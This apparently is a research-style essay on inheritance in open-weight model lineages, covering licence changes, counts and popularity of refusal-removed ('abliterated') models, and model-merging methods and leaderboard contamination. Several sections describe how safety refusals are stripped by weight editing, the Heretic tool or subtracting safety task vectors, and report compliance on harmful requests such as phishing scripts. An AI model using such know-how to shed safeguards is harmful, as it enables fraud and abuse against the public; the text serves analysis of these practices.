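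Makers working separately thus tend to change the same things in the same direction. This result needs some caution because the largest families dominate the figures. A parent with 500 children accounts for 124,750 pairs of siblings. Fine-tunes of one model also share a label naming their parent, which the parent lacks. Unless the researchers removed this label, it would make siblings look more alike.

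Licences show the direction most clearly. In 14.98 per cent of 320,065 cases of inheritance, or about 48,000, the child's licence differed from its parent's. The researchers ordered the 20 most common licences so that as many of these changes as possible ran from earlier to later in the order, and 84 per cent did. The earlier licences are mostly company licences with conditions, such as those for Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama models, and the later ones are mostly permissive or require derivatives to stay open. The Gemma licence, for example, requires anyone who passes on a derivative to pass on Google's terms as well, and it most often changed to Apache 2.0 or MIT, which have no such rule. According to a later summary of the work by Laufer and colleagues, these changes often break the original licence. A section below covers what developers can do about that.

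Other labels changed in a consistent direction too. Derivatives listed fewer languages than their parents, and the remaining ones were increasingly likely to be English. The task label changed in 23 per cent of cases, and 95 per cent of those changes were consistent with a single ordering of tasks.

A derivative's model card was about half as long as its parent's on average, and about 30 per cent of derivatives' cards contained a phrase such as "automatically generated". Such phrases appeared in the cards of fine-tunes and adapters but not in those of merges or conversions, so they probably come from training software that writes cards for its users. Cards can therefore get shorter even if users don't prefer short ones.

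More popular models seem to have longer model cards. *Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared the most-downloaded tenth of 66,909 models with the bottom 80 per cent, and found a median card length of 451 words in the popular group and 234 in the other. Ranking the models by likes gave about the same gap. The researchers make no claim about cause. Popular models may have longer cards because companies write them, or because makers add to a card once people start using the model. The sample also excludes models with fewer than two likes, which removed about 900,000 candidates.

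The Price equation shows how both findings can be true. Suppose one model has a 400-word card and three children, another has a 200-word card and one child, and every child's card is half as long as its parent's. The parents' cards average 300 words and the children's average 175. Selection adds 50 words because the better-documented model has more children, but the halving subtracts 175. Someone who saw only the fall might conclude that users dislike documentation, although the better-documented model is more popular in this example.

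The same reasoning applies to the licences. A difference between parent and child is a Δ*z*, so all of these results concern the modification term. Laufer and colleagues hypothesize that market and community pressures push models in these directions. They did not test whether models with permissive licences leave more descendants than others, which they would need to do to measure the selection term. Makers can also arrive at the same changes without much copying from one another. *Culture without copying or selection* (Acerbi, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2021) describes how people can reach the same result because they all alter things in similar ways, which it calls convergent transformation. For example, thousands of hobbyists might make similar changes because they use the same training program with its default settings. Laufer and colleagues' study is good evidence that derivatives change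 quickly and in consistent directions, at least in how makers describe them, but it has no evidence that popularity caused the changes.

### What a real test needs

To find out whether popularity favours models without refusals, researchers would need to measure behaviour across whole lineages, compare matched siblings and count descendants over time.

Researchers would first need to know which models descend from which. The label naming a model's parent is optional and unverified, and *modelDNA* (2026) cites an earlier finding that more than 60 per cent of models on the hub have no documented parent. Researchers can now recover some of the missing links from the models themselves. The *modelDNA* method reads a small sample of the weights and can estimate the proportions in which a merge combined its parents. *Witness Overlap* (2026) describes a way to identify the base model within a family.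 Its developers tested it on 176 models in 16 families, but they took the correct answers from the same self-declared labels. *LLM DNA* (2025) groups models by how they function, and it placed Microsoft's Orca 2 close to Vicuna, a link that Hugging Face does not document.

Measuring behaviour means giving parent and child models the same requests. There is some evidence that abilities are inherited. *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* (2025) reports that fine-tuning and merging changed scores only modestly on some difficult benchmarks, so an ancestor's score was a reliable guide to its descendant's. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) reports that refusal behaviour is steadier within model families than between them, but its "families" are successive releases from one developer. Meta did not make Llama 3.1 by fine-tuning Llama 2, so their similar refusal rates reflect Meta's training habits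 and are not evidence that the trait passes through the weights.

Comparing matched siblings would control for names, sizes and release dates. Ideally, the same account would have published two derivatives of one base model in the same week, one with refusals and one without. Even then, the two may differ in other ways. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (2026) compares a Gemma and a Qwen model with their refusal-removed versions, both made by the same account. The original models never refused in the decision task, yet the altered models decided differently. Gemma became less confident and Qwen more confident. If a refusal-removed model is more popular than its sibling, users may like the missing refusals or some other change that came with them.

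Descendants take time to appear, so a fair count would cover the same period after each model's release, say six months, and include the many models that have none. It would also need to add up conversions that other accounts publish. Hugging Face's public counters don't provide this history, so researchers would have to record it as it happens.

No study published by early December 2026 appears to combine all of this. The nearest is *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families* (Cebrian, 2026), which uses data from Laufer and colleagues to trace one trait, the ability to take images as well as text. Of 22,928 fine-tunes of text-only models, only 50 gained the trait. Of 1,526 fine-tunes of models that already had it, 1,005 kept it and 521 lost it. With each parent counted once per fine-tune, 6.2 per cent of parents and 4.3 per cent of fine-tunes had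 the trait.

The modification term for fine-tuning was therefore about −1.9 points, so fine-tuning cannot explain why models that read images became more common. Some of the losses are probably only changes of label, since Cebrian did not count models labelled for "visual question answering" as having the trait. The remaining explanations are selection and newcomers, and about 60 per cent of the models with the trait had no recorded parent. The selection term cannot be calculated from Cebrian's figures, which omit how many models of each kind were available to build on.

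A document-reading model from the Korean company Naver was the parent of 28 per cent of the fine-tunes that inherited the trait, and the top three parents together accounted for 49 per cent. Cebrian calls this a founder effect. With so few founders, it is hard to tell whether the trait itself was popular or a few popular models happened to have it.

Cebrian relied on the task labels that makers give their models. This is reasonable for image input, which makers have good reason to advertise, but refusals are harder to identify from labels. A maker can put "uncensored" in a model's name, but that doesn't show how often the model still refuses, and a fine-tune that lost its refusals by accident won't have the word in its name.

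## Models with refusals removed: how many there are and how popular

Model hubs don't record whether a model refuses requests, so anyone counting models with refusals removed has to infer it from names, descriptions or links to other models. Six counts made between July 2025 and September 2026 range from about 6,000 to more than 12,000, mostly because they include different things. All six measure how many of these models people have uploaded, which doesn't show whether people prefer them to comparable models that still refuse. There is little evidence on that question.

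### How removal became cheap

Makers remove refusals either by training a model further, sometimes on ordinary conversations with the refusals deleted, or by editing its weights directly, which is what "abliterated" usually means. Both methods used to take expertise. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) cites a team of researchers who knew the field and spent less than $200 to strip most of the safety training from a 70-billion-parameter model with 2024 technology. Free programs have since automated the work. Removal can now take a few minutes, and an ordinary laptop is enough, according to the NPR report *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (WYSU, 2026).

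*Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a survey of Hugging Face by the AI security company 10a Labs, covers January 2024 to early March 2026. It found an average of about 89 new refusal-removed models a month for the first 22 months. After a program called Heretic began to spread in November 2025, the average rose to about 338 a month. Heretic accounted for 54 per cent of the new models in early 2026, or roughly 180 a month. That leaves more than 150 a month not attributed to Heretic, still well above the earlier average, so either other makers became more active or some Heretic users didn't say what they had used. The number of accounts that had published at least one such model rose from about 640 to 1,055.

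Editing weights directly has also overtaken retraining as a way to remove refusals. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) identified 1,620 models trained on uncensored data and 548 with edited weights, in data up to July 2025. By May 2026, edited models outnumbered those altered by other methods, according to a research consortium supported by the US Department of Homeland Security and quoted by WYSU.

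### Six counts that include different things

Sokhansanj searched Hugging Face for text models whose names, labels or model cards contained words such as "uncensored" or "abliterated". By 9 September 2025 the search had found 8,608 repositories from 1,303 accounts. The search words also included "roleplay", "unlock" and "freed", which a maker might well use for a model that refuses as often as its parent. The search would miss a model with refusals removed if it had a bland name and no description.

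Lin and colleagues tried to find uncensored models by tracing their ancestry, so that a fine-tune could be identified from its parent or training data even if its maker never called it uncensored. They collected 17,104 text models and 1,309 training datasets, and linked each model to its declared parents and data in a network. They then trained a program on 1,218 models known to be uncensored and the same number with safety training, and used it to classify the rest. It labelled 11,598 models as uncensored. In tests on models with known labels, it was right about 99 per cent of the time, but those labels came largely from descriptions by makers and directories. It wrongly labelled as uncensored a small Meta model that has safety training and whose description warns about unpredictable output.

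Their definition is also broader. It covers any model without effective safeguards, including models whose developers never trained them to refuse. Mistral-7B-v0.1, a general-purpose model, is on the list because the French company Mistral released it without such training.

10a Labs separated original models from copies. Its researchers gathered 17,727 candidates by searching keywords and the uploads of prolific makers, then had OpenAI's GPT-5 sort them. GPT-5 rejected 30 per cent as false hits. The remaining 12,360 repositories were 3,471 original models, 8,164 conversions, 547 merges and 178 datasets. No person checked a sample of the sorting, so its error rate is unknown, but 3,471 is still the best available estimate of how many distinct refusal-removed models people made in those 26 months. Most of the larger totals elsewhere are made up of the same models in smaller files.

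The most recent counts come from simple searches. According to WYSU, the hub listed about 600 "abliterated" models in 2024 and more than 6,000 in May 2026. Stokel-Walker reports more than 6,500 models tagged as abliterated, uncensored or heretic in July. *IA sans censure (abliterated)* (Guézennec, 2026), a blog post by a French web consultant, reports that 8,159 models had "abliterated" in their names in September.

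| Source | Date of count | What it includes | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | July 2025 | Text models without safeguards, including conversions and models that never had any | 11,598 |
| Sokhansanj | September 2025 | Text models matching a list of keywords, including conversions | 8,608 |
| 10a Labs | March 2026 | Originals, conversions, merges and datasets published since January 2024 | 12,360 |
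| WYSU | May 2026 | Models listed as "abliterated" | over 6,000 |
| Stokel-Walker | July 2026 | Models tagged with any of three terms | over 6,500 |
| Guézennec | September 2026 | Models with "abliterated" in the name | 8,159 |

These figures don't form a single series. The July search used three terms but found barely more models than the May search, which used one, so the two probably covered different places. The May and September figures are the most comparable. They imply that the number of refusal-removed models grew by up to a third in four months, while the hub as a whole grew by roughly a tenth. Refusal-removed models therefore probably make up a growing share of the hub, but in September only about one model in 380 had "abliterated" in its name.

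### How often the altered models still refuse

To check whether the labels were accurate, Sokhansanj gave 50 requests to 20 of the altered models and five originals. The requests included a phishing script aimed at elderly people, a fake news story about the European Parliament and arguments that women are unsuited to leadership. GPT-5 judged whether each answer complied, and its judgements matched Sokhansanj's on 99.7 per cent of a sample of 300. The altered models complied with 80.0 per cent of the requests on average and the originals with 19.2 per cent.

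Sokhansanj favoured the largest and most recent model in each family when choosing the 20 models, so they may not represent the typical upload. The average for the originals also depends heavily on one model, DeepSeek's version of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, which complied with 39 per cent of requests, while the other four averaged about 14 per cent.

Some of the requests were "unsafe" only under Chinese rules, such as a poem praising Taiwan's sovereignty or a post questioning the Communist Party's role in the Cultural Revolution. Many users would consider it a fault to refuse these. The average therefore mixes political speech with fraud, but compliance also rose from practically zero to more than 75 per cent in the category that included phishing and drug synthesis. It rose least for requests that invited prejudice.

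Lin and colleagues tested 84 models that their program had labelled uncensored and 22 it had labelled censored, using 55 harmful requests. The uncensored models answered 69.29 per cent of the requests and the censored ones 23.12 per cent. They counted a reply as an answer if it contained none of 227 stock refusal phrases, so an evasive or garbled reply could pass. They therefore also had two other models score the replies for harm from 1 to 5. GPT-4o's scores averaged 4.24 for the uncensored models and 1.94 for the censored ones.

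The sample included the parents of the altered models, so their behaviour could be compared directly, which metadata does not allow. Retrained models answered 77.58 per cent of the harmful requests, up from 20.61 per cent for their parents, and edited models answered 68.03 per cent, up from 12.51. Conversions of models that already lacked refusals answered 68.11 per cent, close to their parents' 71.90. With only 12 models for each method, a gap of four points means little. The result is still good evidence that conversion does not restore refusals, and so that the thousands of converted copies behave much like the models they came from.

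In both tests the altered models failed to comply with between a fifth and a third of the requests. In a July 2026 pilot test with requests about terrorism, two models with refusals removed complied with 89 and 100 per cent. The test covered 27 models, 23 of them open-weight. Across all 27, compliance rose from 17 to 42 per cent when the same request came with a research purpose instead of a harmful one. Someone with a plausible story can often get an answer without an altered model, so anyone who downloads one for a harmful purpose mainly gains more reliable compliance.

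### Why people want them

Chatbot users complain about refusals of innocent requests, as WYSU notes, and some object to a company deciding what they may ask. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote Heretic, told NPR that models are tools for retrieving information, much like search engines, and that letting a few companies decide what is acceptable creates a stifling intellectual climate. Sokhansanj suggests that fewer people would turn to fully uncensored models if they could adjust an ordinary one to their own values. That is plausible, since someone who wants a violent scene for a novel doesn't necessarily want help with phishing, but a model with its refusals removed offers both.

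Fiction and role-play, much of it erotic, are the most common specific purposes that makers state. Lin and colleagues matched the tags and descriptions of their 11,598 models against a list of functions, and a model could have several:

| Declared function | Share of models |
|---|---|
| General uncensored content | 44% |
| Erotic or other adult role-play | 30% |
| Sexual content | 21% |
| Adult storytelling | 20% |
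| Violent content | 7% |
| Unrestricted coding | 7% |
| Offensive cybersecurity | 4% |
| Medical advice and anatomy | 3% |
| Hateful or insulting speech | 2% |
| Self-harm and mental health | 2% |

These are shares of uploads, so a model with one user counts as much as a model with a million. Makers who upload many variants of the same role-play model also raise the share for role-play. The researchers label all ten "malicious functionalities", which seems too harsh for medical advice and much of the fiction.

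Security researchers have a professional reason to use models with refusals removed, because they need working attack code to test defences and ordinary models often decline to write it. A startup called Abliteration now sells access to a refusal-removed version of a model from the Chinese laboratory Z.ai for this kind of work, according to 商傳媒's *AI安全擔憂之際 Abliteration反其道推「不說不」模型* (2026), a Taiwanese news report. The product is for developers who find models such as Anthropic's Fable 5 too cautious. The company still blocks text involving child sexual abuse and self-harm. Critics quoted in the report fear a grey market and object to a company selling dangerous functions without oversight.

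Privacy explains why someone runs a model at home, but not why they pick one with refusals removed. Any open-weight model can run on a person's own computer without sending requests to a company, which matters to people with medical questions, confidential documents or unusual tastes. People pick an altered version to discuss a subject that the original model declines.

Criminals use these models too. WYSU reports that on one cybercrime forum, someone recommended Heretic to a user who wanted help with scam calls. Lin and colleagues found 32 relevant listings on three underground forums, 20 of which promoted ready-made services. They also identified 52 commercial websites running on uncensored models. Of these, 37 offered erotic role-play, 15 uncensored chat, 10 hacking help or malicious code, and eight erotic storytelling; some offered more than one. The press had already reported on prompts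 describing child sexual abuse on Muah.AI, a role-play site with over 14,000 active users.

Estimates of how much use is criminal depend on what researchers count. 10a Labs examined 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that used or recommended uncensored models, and classed 25 per cent as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous. Its largest groups were general chatbots, at 37 per cent, and cybersecurity tools and document-processing programs, at 16 per cent each. A cybersecurity tool might serve a defender or an attacker, and it is seldom possible to tell which from the code alone. Lin and colleagues examined a smaller set of 229 and classed 14, or 6 per cent, as explicitly malicious, all of them for adult role-play or storytelling. They judged most of the rest to have harmless purposes.

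None of this shows what share of users has each motive. People run these models on their own machines, where nobody records the requests, and published code covers only people who write and share software.

### A ranking that rewards low refusal

Makers can also compete on willingness to answer. An account called DontPlanToEnd runs the UGI ("Uncensored General Intelligence") Leaderboard on Hugging Face. It scores models on both willingness and accuracy, using about 65 questions and tasks in five subjects that models commonly refuse to discuss. A separate score from 0 to 10 measures willingness alone, and visitors can filter the table by it. The questions are private so that makers can't train their models on them.

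A model that answers everything but gets it wrong does badly on the main score, so a maker who wants a high ranking has to remove the refusals and keep the knowledge. Most people run converted copies, so DontPlanToEnd tests all the models in that form and has noticed little effect of conversion on their willingness to answer, which fits the result from Lin and colleagues.

The leaderboard had about 1,810 likes by June 2026. A year earlier, only two of the models on the list compiled by Lin and colleagues had more likes than that, and the average model on the list had seven. Rankings of this kind clearly have an audience, but nobody has measured whether a high place brings a model more downloads. People who care about refusals may use the leaderboard to find models they would have looked for anyway.

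### Whether popularity favours them

The 8,608 repositories Sokhansanj identified had 43.1 million downloads in total, excluding 837 for which the hub gave no figure. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a single ordinary model, had 38.4 million at the same time. By this measure refusal-removed models are a niche, but automated downloads probably exaggerate the gap.

The figures from Lin and colleagues are much larger, but they don't measure demand for removed refusals. An average of 15,461 downloads for each of 11,598 models makes about 179 million. Mistral-7B-v0.1 accounts for 20 million of these, and the eight most-downloaded entries account for 79 million. All eight are general-purpose models, which people downloaded for every kind of work. None of the ten most-downloaded models has "uncensored" in its name. One of the ten most-liked models does, in tenth place with 585 likes, compared with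 3,900 for Mistral-7B-v0.1.

Sokhansanj, Lin and colleagues, and 10a Labs did not compare altered models with matched ordinary derivatives, and apparently no one else has published such a comparison. Lin and colleagues' pairs of parent and child models are not a substitute, because a company's original has publicity and a head start that a hobbyist's edit lacks.

Whether models with refusals removed are more popular than the average model on the hub depends on how downloads are counted. The 8,608 repositories are equal to about 1 per cent of the 851,000 models in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, and their 43.1 million downloads to about 2 per cent of the 2.2 billion counted there, which would make them twice as popular as average. But the 2.2 billion excludes a user's repeat downloads on the same day, and the 43.1 million includes them. If the total for the same models, including repeat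 downloads, was above about 4.3 billion, as it may well have been, the advantage disappears. The average is also a poor basis for comparison, since most models have hardly any users. Fine-tunes of all kinds receive 21 per cent of the hub's downloads in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, and models with refusals removed can be only a small part of that.

Conversions give a better hint of demand, since they take some effort and serve people who want to run the model. 10a Labs found 2.4 conversions for every original refusal-removed model. For Qwen derivatives in general, the summer 2026 figures imply about one GGUF conversion for every four other derivatives. This roughly tenfold difference is the strongest sign that people want refusal-removed models more than ordinary ones. The comparison is loose, though, because many Qwen derivatives are experiments that nobody would bother to convert, and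 10a Labs counted several file formats besides GGUF. One account also raises the 10a Labs average, since its 192 models led to about 1,800 conversions, or more than nine each, while everyone else's averaged just under two.

Conversions don't always reflect demand either. Three accounts made 52 per cent of them. The largest, mradermacher, takes requests from users and has had about 3,000 public discussions about those requests. Many of its files therefore exist because users asked for them. Another of the three has converted more than 26,000 models, and it converted the refusal-removed ones because it converts nearly everything.

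The same few accounts get most of the downloads. In Sokhansanj's data, the top five had 60.6 per cent of all downloads, and mradermacher alone had 21.5 per cent. (The paper's abstract gives the 60 per cent as the share of the top 5 per cent of accounts, but that would be 65 accounts, and the top 20 alone had 85.8 per cent.) A download may therefore reflect trust in the converter as much as interest in a model without refusals.

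Sokhansanj also reports that quantised copies had only 10.1 per cent of downloads, and concludes that most of them go largely unused. That share, about 4.3 million downloads, looks too low, because mradermacher alone had 9.2 million and all seven of its models in the test sample were quantised GGUF files. Sokhansanj inferred the formats from labels, which makers often leave out, so many quantised copies may have been counted as full-precision.

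Most of the recent growth seems to come from directed modification. Output almost quadrupled within months of Heretic's release, more likely because the models became easier to make than because four times as many people suddenly wanted them. Makers also seem to alter whatever base models are popular at the time. 10a Labs reports that Chinese models were the source of 1 per cent of new repositories in early 2024 and 55 per cent in the second quarter of 2025, and attributes the change to the wide availability of Qwen. A base model's popularity can thus increase the number of refusal-removed derivatives even if nobody prefers them to the original.

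Selection may have played a larger part in which of these models people built software on. Developers published about 30 new applications a month that used uncensored models in mid-2024, and between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. Growth sped up in mid-2025, months before Heretic, so it wasn't a response to the surge in new models. It coincided with improvements to Ollama, a program that downloads and runs models from its own registry. Ollama appears in the descriptions of 43 per cent of the applications, and direct downloads from Hugging Face in 14 per cent. A single model family is used in 30 per cent of the applications, mainly because it is available in Ollama by default, which made it the easiest to load of the thousands on offer.

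Hugging Face's counter doesn't include those Ollama downloads or hosted use. Sokhansanj found only one uncensored model among the 529 on OpenRouter in October 2025, and therefore treats hosted use as negligible. That assumption is less safe now that companies such as Abliteration sell access directly. Venice.ai, another commercial service, paid a hobbyist to make an uncensored model for it, and community accounts then published 73 conversions of that model on the hub.

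## Model merging and how it combines inherited traits

A fine-tune or a conversion inherits its traits from one parent. A merge has two or more parents, so it can combine traits that people developed in separate models. The person merging the models needs no training data and doesn't have to know what the parents learned.

### Why two sets of weights can be combined

Averaging the weights of two unrelated models produces nonsense. Each model's training starts from random numbers, so the two may store the same ability in different groups of weights. Two fine-tunes of the same base don't have this problem, because both start with the same abilities in the same places and fine-tuning moves the weights very little. Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, trained two versions of Gemma 3 1B, a Google model with about a billion parameters, to do different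 jobs. They treated each layer's weights as a direction in a space with one dimension per weight, and found that every layer still pointed within one degree of its original direction.

Successful merging probably depends on more than closeness. *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, a study of models that handle both images and text, attributes it to weight disentanglement, which means that some directions of change in the weights affect only one task. This property arises during initial training, before fine-tuning.

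The arithmetic comes from Ilharco et al. (2023), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*. They defined a task vector as everything that fine-tuning changed:

task vector = fine-tuned weights − base weights

A merge adds the task vectors of several fine-tunes to their common base, each multiplied by a number λ that the maker chooses:

merge = base weights + λ₁ × task vector₁ + λ₂ × task vector₂ + …

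If the λs add up to 1, the base cancels out and the merge is simply a weighted average of the parents.

Suppose a weight is 0.50 in the base model, parent A's training raised it to 0.58, and a higher value makes the model more inclined to explain its reasoning. (In a real model, a trait like this would depend on many weights.) What the merged model inherits depends on what parent B's training did to the same weight.

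| Parent B's change | Average (each λ = ½) | Sum (each λ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| +0.08, the same as A's | 0.58: A's trait kept | 0.66: A's trait doubled |
| None | 0.54: A's trait halved | 0.58: A's trait kept |
| −0.08, the opposite of A's | 0.50: A's trait cancelled | 0.50: A's trait cancelled |

An equal average of four parents keeps a quarter of a change found in only one of them and all of a change found in all four. Averaging therefore favours traits the parents share. ZeroXClem combined four fine-tunes that all had Claude Fable 5 as their teacher, so a plain average would best preserve their imitation of that teacher.

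A maker can also set λ below zero to subtract a trait. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that subtracting the task vector of safety training from a safety-trained model can undo that training. Subtracting too much tends to make the model less fluent.

A model's behaviour doesn't necessarily change in proportion to its weights, so a merge with half of a parent's weight changes may show the parent's trait almost fully or hardly at all. The maker can find out only by testing the merge.

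### What the merging methods do about conflicting changes

Plain averaging does nothing about conflicts. Opposite changes cancel, and changes that only one parent made shrink.

Spherical linear interpolation, or SLERP, is meant to preserve length when two lists of numbers are averaged as vectors. The plain average of two vectors of equal length is shorter than either, because the midpoint of a straight line between two points on a sphere lies inside the sphere. SLERP follows the sphere's surface instead, so its halfway result is the plain average divided by cos(Ω/2), where Ω is the angle between the vectors. This corrects a 29 per cent loss of length when the vectors are at right angles, but only a 0.004 per cent loss when they are one degree apart.

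SLERP made almost no difference for Choudhary and colleagues because MergeKit, the software they used, switches to plain averaging when the angle between models is below about 1.8 degrees, and their models were closer than that. The path can hardly matter for fine-tunes this close together, though kosti, in *A brief analysis of automerger data, feat. SLERP and DARE-TIES LLM merging*, took SLERP's good benchmark results as a sign that spherical paths have an advantage. SLERP also takes only two models at a time, so someone combining four parent models has to merge them in stages.

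TIES does deal with conflicts. Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023), in *TIES-Merging*, identified two kinds of interference: tiny, redundant changes that dilute another parent's useful ones, and changes in opposite directions that cancel. The name stands for trim, elect sign and merge, the method's three steps:

1. Keep only the largest changes in each task vector, typically the top fifth, and set the rest to zero.
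2. For each weight, add up the remaining changes to decide whether the merge should raise it or lower it.
3. Average only the changes that go in the chosen direction, and ignore the others.

Suppose three parents changed a weight by +0.06, −0.05 and +0.01. A plain average gives less than +0.01. TIES first trims the +0.01 as too small. The other two sum to +0.01, which is positive, so the merge uses the full +0.06 and discards the −0.05. In *Resolving Interference When Merging Models*, Yadav, Tam and Choshen compare the process to a vote in which models may disagree or abstain, though a parent with larger changes counts for more.

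DARE, which Le Yu and four colleagues developed, reduces conflicts between parents by deleting a random share of each parent's changes and enlarging the rest to compensate. If it deletes 90 per cent, it multiplies the remaining changes by ten. A change of 0.02 then becomes 0.2 one time in ten and zero otherwise, so it is still 0.02 on average. If two parents changed the same weight, both changes survive only one time in a hundred. Makers can combine DARE with the vote from TIES, and this combination, DARE-TIES, became one of the most common recipes.

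### How merges filled a public leaderboard

Most community makers use MergeKit, which Charles Goddard and colleagues at the American company Arcee described in a 2024 paper. A user writes a short file that lists the parents, the method and the λs, and the software writes out a new model. It does no training, so making a merge takes little more time than downloading the parents.

Meanwhile, Hugging Face had begun to score models for free. Its Open LLM Leaderboard, launched in 2023, tested every model that users submitted on the same questions in the same way, which gave hobbyists public scores they could compare. More than two million people visited it in ten months, according to Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again*.

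Merges soon crowded the rankings. In early 2024 a volunteer helped Hugging Face find merges that their makers hadn't labelled as merges, and posted a list of 13 in the forum thread *Flagging models with incorrect tags*. One of them, neuronovo-7B-v0.3, was a fine-tune of version 0.2, which was a fine-tune of MistralTrix-v1, a model based on a merge of two others. Five of the 13 shared an ancestor, Marcoroni-7B-v3.

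Labonne, a writer of popular tutorials on merging, automated the process with a program called automerger. It picked two models at random from the leaderboard's top 20 and merged them, with a 40 per cent chance of using SLERP and a 60 per cent chance of using DARE-TIES. The public score had become a measure of biological fitness, because only models in the top 20 could have descendants in this program. Among 110 automerger models that kosti collected, five parents served as the base model 47 times in total. The most used, with 14, was StrangeMerges_32-7B-slerp, whose name suggests that it was itself a merge.

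This process raises scores even if no model improves. Suppose someone makes 100 merges that would each answer 70 per cent of all possible questions correctly, and tests them on 1,000 questions. The best of them would score, on average, about 73.6 per cent by luck alone. Merges with shared ancestors tend to get the same questions right, so the real effect would be smaller, but it recurs each time someone merges the top scorers again.

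Leaked test questions made this worse. A user pointed out in *Potential data contamination with regards to ultrafeedback-binarized and Nectar datasets* that two popular training datasets contained prompts from TruthfulQA, one of the leaderboard's tests. Many high-scoring models with seven billion parameters had been trained on these datasets or merged from models that had. In *Disconcerting Perception Surrounding Invisible "Merge" Due to Open LLM Leaderboard Defaults*, a thread started by gate369, an experienced tester wrote that an ordinary fine-tune that scored 66.7 performed about as well as merges that scored around 76. The tester suspected that every model was slightly contaminated and that merging added up the contamination.

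The arithmetic supports only part of that theory. Averaging weakens answers that only one parent memorised but preserves those that all the parents memorised. Parents trained on the same leaked dataset would therefore pass on its answers, and makers who kept only their highest-scoring merges would tend to keep those that retained most of the leaked answers.

Hugging Face responded by hiding merges from the default view. When the user gate369 complained that this stigmatised merges, staff explained that it was almost impossible to reconstruct what had gone into them. Some were merges of merges of models that their makers had since deleted. After a few rounds of merging and training, their test results often didn't carry over to real use. Staff also wanted to stop people from filling the list with near-copies, and thought that most visitors wanted a model to use or fine-tune and had little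 interest in merges.

The filter relied on makers to label their own models but gave them a reason not to. The volunteer in *Flagging models with incorrect tags* soon noticed that some makers had stopped disclosing how they made their models, and that one dismissed questions about training data by calling it proprietary. Hugging Face began to reject models with very short model cards, but found no good way to require more. It also flagged some models that weren't merges, including a direct fine-tune by a Chinese university. Months later, in *merged models marked as non merged in the leaderboard*, fblgit was still finding models that makers had submitted as non-merged even though the models' own descriptions mentioned merging.

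In June 2024 Hugging Face replaced all the tests with harder ones and let users vote on which models to evaluate first. Some models moved by as many as 59 places, according to *Challenging Human-Level Models*. The first top ten under the new tests contained no hobbyist merges, but this is weak evidence about their quality, because Hugging Face had started with a hand-picked list of models.

By then it had evaluated more than 7,500 models, and noted that the community rarely used many of them, including some at the top of the rankings. A few of those had gone through more than 20 successive rounds of fine-tuning and merging. People mostly used new models from large developers. A high score was therefore more likely to make a merge a parent of other merges than to bring it users.

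In March 2025, a Hugging Face staff member, burtenshaw, announced that the leaderboard was "completed, retired, dead" and recommended more specialised rankings. The leaderboard had evaluated more than 11,000 models, according to Hugging Face's *OpenEvals*. One commenter, who said their model had been the best fine-tune of Mistral 7B, complained that hobbyists no longer had a way to measure their models against others.

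### Software that breeds and scores candidates

Automerger chose parents by score but combined them with fixed settings. Evolutionary merging also searches for the best settings. The software creates many candidate recipes, scores them, keeps the best, and varies and recombines those to make the next round.

Tokyo-based Sakana AI published the best-known early example in 2024, and the paper appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025. The company merged a Japanese language model with two models trained for mathematics in English, all fine-tunes of Mistral 7B, using a search to tune about two numbers per layer. The merged model solved 52 per cent of a set of school mathematics problems in Japanese, while its best parent solved 30 per cent. Answers counted only if the explanation was in Japanese, which lowered the two mathematics models' scores. Even so, the merge clearly combined skills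 that no single parent had together.

In *Darwin Family*, Kim, Hong and colleagues (2026) at the South Korean company VIDRAFT extended the idea. They describe each recipe with 14 numbers, which they call a genome, and refer to the two parent models as father and mother. The numbers set how much the child takes from each parent overall, in different kinds of component and in six blocks of layers. They also set how many changes the software deletes at random.

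The search first evolves 50 genomes over 20 generations, selecting among them by an estimated score to avoid building each model. It then builds the best candidates and tests them on reasoning questions.

The researchers also run 123 prompts through the parents to estimate which parts matter most for reasoning. Another number in the genome, τ, sets the weight given to that estimate, so each part's mixing ratio is τ times the estimate plus (1 − τ) times the genome's ratio. For the main model, τ ended up at 0.56.

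That model, Darwin-27B-Opus, has Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B as its father model and a fine-tune trained on reasoning written by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as its mother model. The search took about five hours on a single data-centre graphics card. Darwin-27B-Opus scored 86.9 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and ranked sixth on the test's public leaderboard in April 2026.

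| Test | Father | Mother | Simple average | Darwin-27B-Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 85.5% | 86.2% | 86.1% | 86.9% |
| ARC-Challenge | 71.0% | 74.0% | 75.0% | 77.9% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 75.4% | 78.2% | 76.8% | 77.6% |
| Average of nine tests | 76.7% | 77.6% | 77.5% | 78.6% |

The gains are small. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so the child answered about three more correctly than its father and one or two more than its mother. The researchers give a margin of error of 4 points either way for the nine-test average, which is four times the child's lead over the mother. On MMLU the child scored lower than the mother.

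Kim and colleagues also chose the final model by its scores on reasoning tests, and they don't describe checking it on a separate set of questions. Part of its lead may therefore be luck from picking the best of many candidates. When they removed the estimate of which parts mattered and relied on the genome alone, the merge scored 84.4 per cent, below both parents.

There may also be less combining here than the family terms suggest. If the ratios add up to 1, a two-parent merge equals the father plus some fraction of the difference between mother and father. The mother appears to be a fine-tune of the father, so that difference is what the extra training changed, and the search mostly sets how much of it to keep in each part of the network. In the genome the search selected, the mother's share was 15 per cent for the attention components, which route information between words, and 88 per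 cent for the feed-forward components, which process it.

Other Darwin models have more mixed ancestry. One with about four billion parameters is a third-generation merge that combines an earlier Darwin merge with a model of a different design. Its makers found little benefit from merging parents with similar strengths and weaknesses, and acknowledge that merging can't recover a skill neither parent has.

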